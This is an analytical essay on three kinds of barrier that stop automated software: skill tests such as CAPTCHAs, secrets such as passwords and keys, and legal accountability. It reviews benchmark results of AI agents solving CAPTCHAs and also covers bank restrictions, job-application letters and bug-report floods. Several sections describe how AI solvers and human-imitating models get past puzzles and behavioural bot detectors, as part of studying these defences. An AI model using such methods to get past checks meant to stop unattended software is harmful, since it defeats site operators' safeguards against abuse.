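# Puzzles, secrets and legal responsibility: three kinds of barrier to automated action, and how fast each erodes

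## Three reasons a barrier can stop a machine

Barriers to automated action are the checks that software meets when it tries to act, such as picture puzzles, long forms, passwords, hardware keys, identity checks and required signatures. Some are meant to keep programs out, while others, such as tedious forms, do so only because the work used to take a person. Friction is anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or impossible for whoever attempts it, and a gate is a point in a process where a check lets an action through or stops it. The most important software here is the AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding an invoice, logging in to a bank and paying the invoice.

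### One bank transfer, three gates

An online transfer takes a customer about a minute. The customer fills in a form with the payee, account number and amount, then presents a credential, which is whatever a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password or a login token. Stronger credentials rely on a private key, the secret half of a key pair. The customer's phone or a separate device signs the payment with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public half, which need not be secret. The money then leaves an account whose owner the bank identified when the account opened, through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the procedure a business uses to establish who its customer is. If the payment turns out to be a mistake or a fraud, there is a named person or company to dispute the loss with.

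An agent can fail at each of these points for a different reason. It may fill in the form incorrectly, or it may not have the key. Even if it does everything right, it cannot be the account holder, because AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

Legal responsibility can be enough to stop a machine, as American banks showed in October 2026. Four of the biggest now turn away customers who give an agent their login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), a trade-press report. Such an agent has the secret and may well fill in the form perfectly. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorised. The bank also wants a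 human to approve money leaving an account. Liability is probably not the only reason for the restrictions. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-yielding products, and banks have an obvious interest in preventing that.

Wells Fargo used a contract to settle who is liable for an agent's instructions. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the agreement, in force since 24 November 2026, under which the bank treats any instruction from a customer's agent as the customer's own, without further verification. The change required no better software and no new key.

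### The three kinds and how to tell them apart

A capability-gap barrier stops machines only while they do some task worse, or at higher cost, than people. A secret-based barrier opens only to someone who has information that nobody can feasibly guess or compute. An accountability-based barrier opens only when an identifiable person or organisation becomes legally answerable for the action. In the bank transfer, these barriers are the form, the key and the account holder's legal responsibility, respectively.

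Three thought experiments sort a gate into its kind:

1. Give the machine more skill and nothing else. If it now passes, the gate was a capability-gap barrier.
2. Give any machine, however crude, the secret. If it now passes, the gate was a secret-based barrier.
3. Imagine a flawless machine that holds every secret. If the gate stays shut because nobody answers for the result, it is an accountability-based barrier.

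"Skill" in the first test means skill at the task the gate sets. A password is therefore not a capability gap just because a clever machine could talk a clerk into revealing it. The machine would have obtained the secret, which is one of the ordinary ways secret-based barriers fail.

Only the capability-gap barrier distinguishes machines from people. A password stops anyone who doesn't have it, whether a program or a person who has forgotten it. A barrier based on accountability admits a corporation but may keep out a ten-year-old. A barrier can therefore be very good at stopping unattended software without testing whether the user is human, and one that does test for this may be the weakest of the three.

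Most real gates string several checks together. The tests then apply to each check separately, and the answers often differ.

### Six examples

The distorted-text puzzle is the classic CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It is only a capability-gap barrier. A program with enough skill can pass it without knowing a secret, because the answer is in the picture, and solving it makes nobody liable for anything. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that recent language models can beat existing CAPTCHAs.

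A one-time code looks like a puzzle on the screen, since both ask the user to type characters into a box, but it relies on a secret. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the mechanism. The customer's device and the service share a secret key. Each combines the key with the time or a counter to produce the same short number, which may have as few as six digits. The service accepts each code only once and disables the device after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row. Someone guessing a six-digit code therefore has about one chance in 10,000 of getting it right before the lockout. Greater intelligence does not improve those odds, but even a ten-line script can pass if someone gives it the current code.

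The second test needs more care with a hardware token, a device that signs with a private key it never reveals. NIST requires designs that prevent the attached computer from extracting the key, so nobody can give the key to a machine, but somebody can let a machine use it by leaving the token plugged in. Some tokens guard against this by requiring a button press for each login, which NIST calls a sign of "authentication intent". The button adds a small capability-gap barrier to the secret-based one, because software alone can't press it, although a cheap motor could. Pressing the button does not by itself make a person legally responsible for what follows.

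Filing a tax declaration involves all three barriers. A machine must first be able to work out the figures. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that the effort of a voluntary return deters people who expect only a small refund, and they expect agents to remove much of that effort. The machine also needs a secret to log in to the tax portal. Even with both, it would still be filing on behalf of a taxpayer, whom the authority can pursue if the figures are false.

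The job application form worked as a filter because it was annoying to fill in, though employers mostly did not design it to stop machines. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues that people used to apply for far fewer jobs than would have been wise, so employers could reasonably read every application. In software hiring, he writes, AI-assisted applications now flood the public portals, and applying through them is futile. A machine can overcome this kind of barrier by becoming more skilled or by using the same skill with less effort, so the definition of a capability gap has to include effort. Mowshowitz writes as an observer and gives no figures, but the mechanism is clear enough.

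Two websites can both advertise an age check and have different kinds of barrier. One method consults banking records. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Briefing Slides February 2026* (2026) rates this method as highly accurate, easy to get round with access to an adult's account and difficult otherwise. For a machine, this is a secret-based barrier, because the machine can pass with the adult's login. Another method estimates age from a live picture of the visitor's face, and it works only while software cannot fake a convincing face.

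### Relatives of the scheme

The three-way scheme is an analytic tool drawn from several fields, including computer security, public administration and the law on responsibility for other people's actions. It is not a standard taxonomy, and the most similar schemes divide the subject differently.

The most familiar classification is the security trio of something you know (a password), something you have (a token) or something you are (a fingerprint). It sorts ways of proving that a claimant is the right account holder, so it doesn't cover puzzles that any human may solve, or legal responsibility. Nearly all of the trio falls within the secret-based kind of barrier. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* says that authenticators, the things people log in with, "always contain or comprise a secret", and this applies to tokens as much as passwords. Biometrics are the exception. Other people can see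 a face, so a face check relies on the difficulty of presenting a fake one, which is a capability gap. NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator and rules out voice comparison.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that would let people show a website they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential, after an offline step such as appearing in person. The holder could then use cryptography to prove possession of it. The design relies on what the paper calls "two important deficits of AI": AI systems cannot convincingly mimic people offline, and they cannot bypass state-of-the-art cryptography.

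The second of these deficits is a secret-based barrier. The offline deficit is a capability gap by the first test, but a much wider one than an on-screen puzzle relies on, since closing it would take a machine that can pass for a person face to face. The proposal deliberately omits an accountability-based barrier. A website could use the credential to keep a rule-breaker from returning, but it would learn nothing about the holder's legal identity and so would have nobody to sue.

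Adler and colleagues also sort existing defences by how they fall short. CAPTCHAs and other behavioural filters are "not robust to highly capable AI", and neither are selfies with an identity card. Phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys fall short because they are not scarce, so one operator can collect many. This division largely matches the distinction between barriers that rely on a gap in ability and those that rely on possession of a credential.

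*aCAPTCHA* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking what an entity can do from checking who it is, and says that identity credentials also establish accountability. The bank case is a reason to treat identity and accountability separately, because the agents that the banks turned away had valid credentials, but it was still unsettled who would pay for their mistakes.

### Barriers built for human users

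Research on infrastructure for AI agents treats the same barriers as obstacles that legitimate software should not have to face. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) describe an imaginary entrepreneur setting up a small software business. To register a web address, he opens an account, chooses a password, enters card details and types in a code from his phone. To rent servers, he repeats much of this and then clicks through menus. They argue that these services are designed for a human operator at every step, and that CAPTCHAs that once kept out abuse now block agents with legitimate business. Both authors work at Fewsats, a company with an interest in payments by agents, which gives them a reason to see the obstacles as large.

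Their description is still convincing, but it combines problems that the tests separate. A better agent can get through menus and puzzles, and any agent with access to the phone can supply the code from it. Neither ability makes anyone responsible for the bill. Chan and colleagues address that gap with what they call identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to whoever registered it. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only when a dispute required it.

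An agent stopped by a barrier can easily mistake one kind for another. *The Signup Wall*, an anonymous, undated post from Field Notes Studio, a self-described AI-run company, lists the sign-up pages that defeated its agents with a puzzle about rotated images, a blocklist of throwaway email addresses, or a code sent by text message. The post concludes that the web has an "accountability floor", a deliberate demand that a human take responsibility for each account. The post is weak evidence, and it mistakes other barriers for a requirement of responsibility. A program with better vision would solve the image puzzle without anyone taking responsibility, and the text message goes to whoever controls the phone number. The websites' owners may have wanted an accountable human, but they installed a puzzle and a secret, so these barriers will erode the way puzzles and secrets do.

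### The claim to be tested

A barrier's erosion rate is how fast it loses its power to stop unattended software. The three kinds should erode at very different rates. Capability-gap barriers should erode fastest, because every better or cheaper model weakens them. Secret-based barriers should hold up well against computation, regardless of what holders do with their secrets. Accountability-based barriers should change only with law, contracts or institutional habits, rather than with technical progress.

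Parts of this claim have already been published. Schmitz and colleagues write that some forms of friction "may erode as AI capabilities advance", but class measures that lower the expected benefit of applying, such as fines for unsuccessful applications, as robust to those advances. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, treats licensing and fiduciary rules as creating "friction floors independent of AI capability". Neither paper measures and compares how fast the three kinds of barrier erode. The claim would be wrong if, in practice, secrets leaked about as quickly as models learned to solve puzzles, or if the people legally responsible for machines stopped checking them so soon that their signatures no longer prevented any automated action.

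## Puzzles and behaviour checks that machines used to fail

### What happens in a CAPTCHA

Websites use CAPTCHAs to protect steps such as opening an account or posting a comment. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the check works. The browser shows one or more images with an instruction, such as clicking every square that contains a traffic light. The correct answer stays on a server that the visitor can't access. After the visitor submits an answer, the browser receives a token and forwards it to the website. The website checks with the company that supplies the CAPTCHA whether the token represents a pass, then accepts or rejects the visitor's request.

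Google's reCAPTCHA is the most widely used puzzle of this sort. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) describe its second version in detail in *Robot Visions*. In this version, Google first scores the visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history, and a visitor with a good enough score gets through with one click. Others may have to solve several puzzles in a row. Each puzzle shows either nine separate photographs or one photograph cut into 16 squares. If the visitor doesn't submit an answer within about two minutes, the session lapses and they have to start again.

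Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the theory behind the test in 2003, in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. They borrowed their reasoning from cryptography, and argued that a CAPTCHA is safe as long as some problem in AI stays unsolved, just as a cipher is safe as long as some mathematical problem does. They counted a problem as hard if no existing program could solve it and AI researchers agreed that writing one would be difficult. They argued that the puzzle is useful whether or not anyone breaks it, because an unbroken puzzle lets websites tell people from programs, and breaking one solves an open problem in AI.

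The argument fits the history fairly well. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how distorted text gave way to photographs and then to logic puzzles, each time because programs had learned the previous task. But the progress came mostly from work that wasn't aimed at these puzzles, and the broken puzzles were a by-product. Some ways around a puzzle, such as paying a person to solve it, also teach nobody anything. And progress in AI does little to help the owner of a website full of spam. The founding argument already treats the barrier as temporary.

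### The gap and the price of a pass

The strength of a puzzle is the gap *h − m(c)*, where *h* is the share of people who pass and *m(c)* is the share of machine attempts that pass when the operator spends at most *c* per try. The definition includes cost because the task was meant to be easy for people and expensive for software. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) calls this premise "economic rather than cryptographic". A machine that always passes at $100 a try closes the gap for a thief with a rich target, but not for a spammer, who gains far less from each try.

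Websites have to allow several tries, because people slip. If a machine passes a single try with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one pass in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An AI solver called Halligan reached a 60.7% solve rate in 2025, so it fails a single try 39.3% of the time. If tries are independent, it fails three in a row about 6% of the time (0.393³) and gets through within three tries about 94% of the time.

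If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a pass takes 1/*p* tries on average and costs *c/p*. Limiting the number of tries doesn't change the cost per pass, because it reduces successful sessions and spending in the same proportion. Sivakorn and Gottlieb put Halligan's running cost at 2.4 cents per challenge, so a pass costs at most 4 cents.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that tries are independent. Suppose a solver always passes half of the puzzle types and passes the other half only 21.4% of the time. Its average pass rate is still 60.7%. But if the website follows each failure with another puzzle of the same type, the solver gets through within three tries only about 76% of the time, because its failures cluster on the types it is bad at.

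According to Wang and colleagues, services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge and solve 80% to 90% on the first try. That works out at about 0.6 to 2.5 cents per pass, so Halligan was probably more expensive than a person. However bad machines were at ordinary image puzzles, a determined spammer never had to spend more than a few cents to pass one, because people could be paid to solve it.

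### Why harder puzzles shut out people

Making puzzles harder in response to better automated solvers lowers the pass rate for people as well as machines, so the gap between them may not widen. People already fail some puzzles meant to be easy for them. They passed 93.3% in *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of puzzles for testing AI agents. Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that even simple challenges deter a significant fraction of legitimate users.

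Retries help someone who misclicked, but not a blind visitor facing a grid of photographs, whose chance of passing is close to zero on every try. Liu and colleagues, who design harder puzzles themselves, acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately. Other people fail for reasons unrelated to ability. A commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, with years in biology and genomics, reported getting stuck on level four of a CAPTCHA-themed game, unable to work out which pictures counted as vegetables.

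A website that wants customers must keep its puzzles easy enough for a hurried, slightly distracted person to solve. Such a person's ability stays roughly the same from year to year while machines improve, which is the basic reason to expect the gap between them to close.

### What the tests found

The closest thing to a repeated measurement uses a single collection of puzzles, *Open CaptchaWorld*. Luo and colleagues assembled 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws, dice to add up and icons to click in order. They left out distorted text and simple photo classification because basic programs could already solve those. AI agents attempted the puzzles in a real browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0%, compared with 93.3% for people. Each agent attempted each type only once, so 40% probably means eight puzzles out of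 20. Spending more did not reliably help. The run with o3 cost $66.40, while one with the older o1 cost $94.60 and scored 5%.

Wang and colleagues took 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection and gave the images directly to seven models, without a browser. GPT-5 did best, solving 59.4% with the on-screen instruction and 60.7% with a more careful one. (The match with Halligan's rate is a coincidence.) Models did well on recognition puzzles, but on six types, including counting dice and clicking icons in order, the average across models stayed below 20%. GPT-5 would describe the right way to count the dice, then answer 92 when the total was 69. On the easy types, a GPT-5 pass took tens of seconds and cost less than 10 cents, while on the six hard types it cost ten to a hundred times as much. At a budget of 10 cents, the gap had largely closed for recognition puzzles but not for counting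 and precise pointing.

Newer models did better on at least some of these puzzles. Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory as *Open CaptchaWorld*, reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every animal-selection puzzle and 80% to 90% of the "bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a line. Better software around the model also helps. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* tested the 225 puzzles again with models from 2025. Its purpose-built solver scored 21.3 to 25.8 points higher than a plain browser agent running the same model, and its best score was 46.8%.

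Commercial puzzles better reflect what a bot meets in practice. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, a 2025 paper by Teoh and colleagues, introduces a solver called Halligan and tests it on 2,600 challenges of 26 types drawn from paid services and popular websites. Halligan solved 1,577 of them without training on the puzzles. Carrying out a solution took a median of 6.3 seconds, well within the range for people. More than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off.

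Google's puzzle gave ordinary agents more trouble. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, from autumn 2025, tested three models on Google's demonstration page, in 75 trials altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%, largely because GPT-5 reasoned until time ran out. These rates include retries. On single challenges of the 16-square type, each model passed less than 2%. Roundtable sells a rival way of detecting bots, so it benefits if Google's puzzle looks weak, but these figures make the puzzle look stronger than most.

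A year later, much smaller programs solved the same puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free image models that run on an ordinary laptop and had not been trained on CAPTCHAs. Their solver passed 58% of the nine-photograph challenges and 43.5% of the 16-square ones in a set of stored examples. It passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions, where it could try again. The researchers started every session with a fresh browser and no Google account, so the solver gained nothing from a trusted history.

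Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested a CAPTCHA solver against a defender that adapts. Their solver combines a fast image classifier with a slower general model, whose answers train the classifier. The solver scored 85.4% across 16 kinds of object. They then simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA operator altered its images every month to defeat the classifier. These alterations could drive the classifier's accuracy to zero, but the solver recovered in every round without human help. The simulated operator could only alter the images, whereas a real one can also change the task.

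*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) reports the highest score for a general agent. It tested eight models on ten families of puzzle in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 90.0% on clean pages, 79.2% on pages with distracting clutter and 62.0% on harder variants. Most of the other models scored far lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company, passed 35.4% on clean pages. The main results include no human pass rate, so they don't show how the models compare with people.

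### Why these scores do not make a trend line

The results of 40% in 2025 and 90% in 2026 are very weak evidence of a trend, because the tests count different things as a success.

| Test | Strongest solver | What counts as one success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | one puzzle in a browser, first try | 40.0% |
| *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* | Halligan, using GPT-4o | one commercial-style challenge | 60.7% |
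| Roundtable | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one visit to Google's demo page, with retries | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | one answer to a stored puzzle, no browser | 60.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | one puzzle on a clean simulated page | 90.0% |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | free laptop models | one live Google session, with retries | 92.6% |
| Salman and Bicakci | classifier plus small open model | apparently one photograph named correctly | 85.4% |

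The 85.4% in the last row is the share of photographs named correctly, not the share of puzzles passed. If a pass required naming all nine photographs in a grid correctly, that accuracy would give a pass rate of only about 24%. The real rate should be higher, because the solver only has to decide whether each photograph shows the requested object.

The choice of puzzles and surrounding software can affect scores more than the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 5.7% in Luo and colleagues' browser test, but the same model inside Halligan solved 60.7% of a different set. Three models almost never passed Google's 16-square puzzles in Roundtable's trials, yet they matched people on nine-photograph and 16-square puzzles in a later laboratory study by the same researchers, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). In the later study,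 the model received a screenshot and output its next move, and separate software carried out the click.

A more capable model can do worse, as with GPT-5's timeouts. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another example, in which a solver rejected a correct answer from a tiny script and lost 20 points, while weaker models followed their instructions.

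Benchmark averages that weight every puzzle type equally also mislead because websites use some types far more often than others. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified 2,095 websites with CAPTCHAs and used web traffic to estimate how often a visitor would meet each of 18 types. Nine-photograph grids and 16-square grids together made up about 71% of encounters. Clicking icons in order, one of the hardest tasks for models, made up less than 0.4%.

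None of these benchmarks covers the models of late 2026. Even *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026), a September study of puzzles based on motion, tests nothing newer than models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence on later models is anecdotal and conflicting. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's most powerful models running out of time on an odd-one-out puzzle, but also cites unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared all 48 levels of the game the biologist failed to beat. Schneier concludes that it's hard to know what to believe.

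The two grid layouts account for most of the puzzles visitors meet, and free software on a laptop now gets through Google's version of them in more than nine sessions out of ten. The most common puzzle therefore no longer stops a machine whose operator wants to get past it, although without a trend line it is much harder to say how fast that happened.

### Watching how the visitor behaves

Operators have responded by checking how a visitor behaves instead of relying on the answer alone. Some checks look for traces that automation software leaves in a browser. The third version of reCAPTCHA shows no puzzle. It monitors signals in the background and scores each visitor from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and each website decides what score to accept. If the score is inconclusive, the website can fall back on a picture puzzle, which a bot can solve. Sivakorn and Gottlieb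 call this fallback the weakest link in the chain.

Such a score combines a test of skill, moving a pointer like a person, with a secret-based check, having a trusted account. The account is closer to a credential, because even a crude bot may pass if it runs in a browser where somebody with a good reputation is signed in.

The skill part can be demanding. Song and colleagues repeated eight of their puzzle families, this time also requiring the record of clicks and drags to fit the way the puzzle is meant to work. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell less, from 71.3% to 45.0%, which put it in first place. The models reached many of the right answers by the wrong steps. Without a human score under the same rules, nobody can tell how many real visitors such a check would block.

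Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short tasks from cognitive psychology, each lasting less than a minute, to 97 people and three AI models, which completed 150 runs in total. On 13 of the tasks, the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier on how each person or model approached the tasks, for example whether they stuck with a choice after a win. On those 13 tasks, it reached an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for a classifier given only the results. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen machine, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

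This signal is real, but a website would find it hard to use alone. An AUC of 0.88 means that when a randomly chosen machine is compared with a randomly chosen person, the machine looks more human about one time in eight. Wherever the website sets its threshold, it will admit some machines, block some people or do both.

The same study also tested models trained to behave like people. Without this training, models from the major laboratories fooled a classifier in at most 20% of runs. For three of the tasks, the researchers trained open models directly on the human patterns that the classifier used. These models fooled it in 66% of runs on average, and the largest did so in 90.5%. On a task they hadn't been trained on, the rate was about 20%.

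Imitation didn't carry over from one task to another, so an operator could defend against it by continually changing the tasks. The authors, most of whom work at Proof of Human, a company that sells this kind of detection, propose doing this. But the trained models passed just by becoming better at acting like people. They had no secret, and nobody became answerable for them. A behaviour check therefore relies on a capability gap and has the same weakness as a puzzle, although the skill is harder to observe and copy.

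The operator's list of signals can be seen as a secret, but knowing part of it helps an attacker far more than knowing part of a cryptographic key. When Rmus and colleagues trained models on some features of a task and judged them on others, the models still fooled the classifier 39% of the time.

Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reported in 2025 that Google's reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect AI agents using real browsers, including OpenAI's Operator. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detectors that work without a visible puzzle, including reCAPTCHA v3, and found significant differences in how well they caught modern bots and AI agents. Roundtable's own detector was one of the five, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently.

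Statistics from live traffic cannot show how much automated traffic goes undetected. Detection systems can measure only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), so they count a bot that imitates people well enough as a person.

### Are puzzles finished?

Sivakorn and Gottlieb think picture puzzles "may have reached the end of their useful life". Liu and colleagues consider even a 50% machine pass rate a critical failure and think a sound defence has to push the rate close to zero, a standard that almost any existing puzzle would fail.

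hCaptcha (2026), which supplies CAPTCHAs, disagrees. It concedes that solvers have kept improving over the past decade, but maintains that its puzzles are changing with them and still work. On its account a puzzle is one tool among several, and it earns its place by raising an attacker's costs and slowing the attack down. The company obviously has a product to defend. The argument about cost doesn't depend on that, however, and the arithmetic supports part of it.

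The two sides mean different things when they say that puzzles "work". At 1 cent per pass, a million fake accounts cost $10,000, which makes a scheme unprofitable if it earns less than a cent from each. An AI agent that opens a single account for its user pays that cent only once, a negligible amount. Puzzles can therefore still reduce bulk abuse long after they have stopped keeping machines out. The agents that matter most here act only once or twice for a user, so they are held back mainly by their own clumsiness and the time limit, and both should matter less as agents get faster and steadier.

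There is also good evidence that redesigning puzzles works for a while. Wang and colleagues added hidden counting and precise pointing to a puzzle that leading models solved more than 95% of the time, which cut their success rate to 0%. Liu and colleagues built 27 new families of puzzle, on which people scored 98.8% and the best model 5.9%. That model's attempts cost $3,122, or more than $100 for every puzzle it solved, so hardly anyone would bother to attack at that price.

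The second result should carry less weight, because the designers tested candidate puzzles on a Google model and kept only those it mostly failed, which made a low score at launch almost guaranteed. Nobody has shown how long such a puzzle lasts once it protects something valuable and solvers start training on it. The laboratory's previous collection is a discouraging precedent, because nine months after it appeared, machines could solve some of its puzzle types 100% of the time.

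Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* argues that people and language models work under such different constraints that scaling AI "will only widen this gap". That may be true of models that nobody has trained to seem human, but a bot's operator can choose to train for this, and Roundtable's own experiment shows how much a little of the right training can help. The disagreement is about whether defenders can invent new tasks that are easy for people faster than imitators can learn them. Some defenders are turning instead to keys held inside a visitor's device, which do not depend on machines failing at a task.

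## Forms, letters and reports as filters of effort

Complaints, cover letters and bug reports worked as filters in the same way as the job application form. Writing them took time, which limited how many arrived until software could produce acceptable text with little effort.

### How effort screens applicants

Suppose a claim has a chance *q* of success, would pay *B* and costs *c* to make. It is worth filing when

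*qB* > *c*.

Schmitz and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Nichols and Zeckhauser for this idea. They note that individuals rarely calculate so carefully, but that the rule often describes a whole population well.

In an invented example, a complaint to a company takes 40 minutes to write, and the customer's time is worth $20 an hour, so complaining costs about $13. A customer with a genuine grievance has a 50% chance of a $100 refund, which makes the complaint worth $50. A customer without one has a 5% chance, which makes it worth $5. The first customer gains about $37 by complaining, while the second would lose about $8 and so doesn't complain. This filters out the second customer before the company reads anything, and any cost between $5 and $50 would have the same effect.

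If software writes the complaint for ten cents, the genuine complaint is worth $49.90 after costs and the frivolous one $4.90, so both customers send one. That price is plausible. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that having AI write and submit an appeal over council tax, a British property tax, takes one click and costs about 12p.

As writing takes less time, the filter keeps working until complaining costs less than a frivolous complaint is worth. If a better tool cut the 40 minutes to 20, complaining would cost $6.67 and the frivolous customer would still stay away. Below 15 minutes, the cost drops under $5 and the filter stops working. Real claims vary in value, so the change is more gradual in practice, but an office can still see little difference for years and then a sharp rise in complaints.

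### Cover letters on a freelancing website

Readers can also learn something about a writer from the effort the writing took. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a demanding action reveals ability if able people find it easier than others do, because then only they find it worth taking. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether application letters worked this way on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital jobs. The data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored how well letters fitted the job description, and click records showed how long applicants took.

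Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Applicants with better letters were also more likely to finish the job. After the release, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored letter fell sharply, and a good letter no longer predicted a finished job. Among letters written with the job website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

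| Freelancer.com coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Median time per application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds (from March 2024) |
| Applications from people never hired there | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Success rate per application (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs filled (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |

Faster writing probably isn't the only reason applications doubled. Half the applicants already took 42 seconds or less, so they had little time to save. The average applicant sent only 23% more applications than before, and most of the increase came from more applicants per job. Some of the additional applicants may have needed AI to write a passable letter, while others may have been short of work.

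To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the older data, then removed the letters. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found no evidence of a change in overall matching or wages on the actual website in the six months after the AI tool arrived. It found that employers instead relied more on applicants' records of past work.

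That record may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, and newcomers have no record at all. A freelancing website is also a favourable case, because it stores everyone's work history. An employer reading letters from strangers has less other information to judge them by.

### Bug reports to curl

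The curl project, which maintains a free and very widely used program for transferring data, has had trouble with bad machine-written reports and then with good ones. In April 2019 it began paying rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. According to the website CoClaw, the scheme uncovered 87 confirmed flaws for just over $100,000. But by July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Each report typically occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each, so a report that took its sender almost no effort used up between 1.5 and 12 hours of expert time.

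Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first tried milder remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Unable to raise *c* in the formula, curl cut *B* by ending its rewards at the end of January 2026.

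The junk reports then disappeared, but the total kept growing. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, roughly the level before AI. If the volume doubled while the genuine share tripled, the team was receiving about six times as many reports of real flaws. Ending the reward may have helped remove the junk, but better AI tools are the likelier cause, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

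The good reports put the team under more strain than the junk had. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that during July the project would accept vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October, about ten new reports a day arrived during one stretch that month. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. The AI company Anthropic then sent one file with 45 findings from a single scan. By Stenberg's letter of 14 November, the team had confirmed five of them as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs.

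The simple screening model doesn't account for this failure because it covers only whether the right people apply. The effort of writing also limited how many letters the office had to read. If writing becomes so easy that 100 people with genuine claims all send letters, an office that can read only 20 will be overwhelmed, even though none of the claims is frivolous.

### Courts and government offices

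American federal courts provide a much longer before-and-after series. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT, people without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases, and the trend was nearly flat. Afterwards their share averaged 16.94%, rose by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter. The average number of cases they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell slightly.

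The surge happened even though federal courts charge a filing fee. Plaintiffs can avoid paying it in advance only by declaring, under penalty of perjury, that they cannot afford it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the surge did not come mainly from people who filed without paying upfront.

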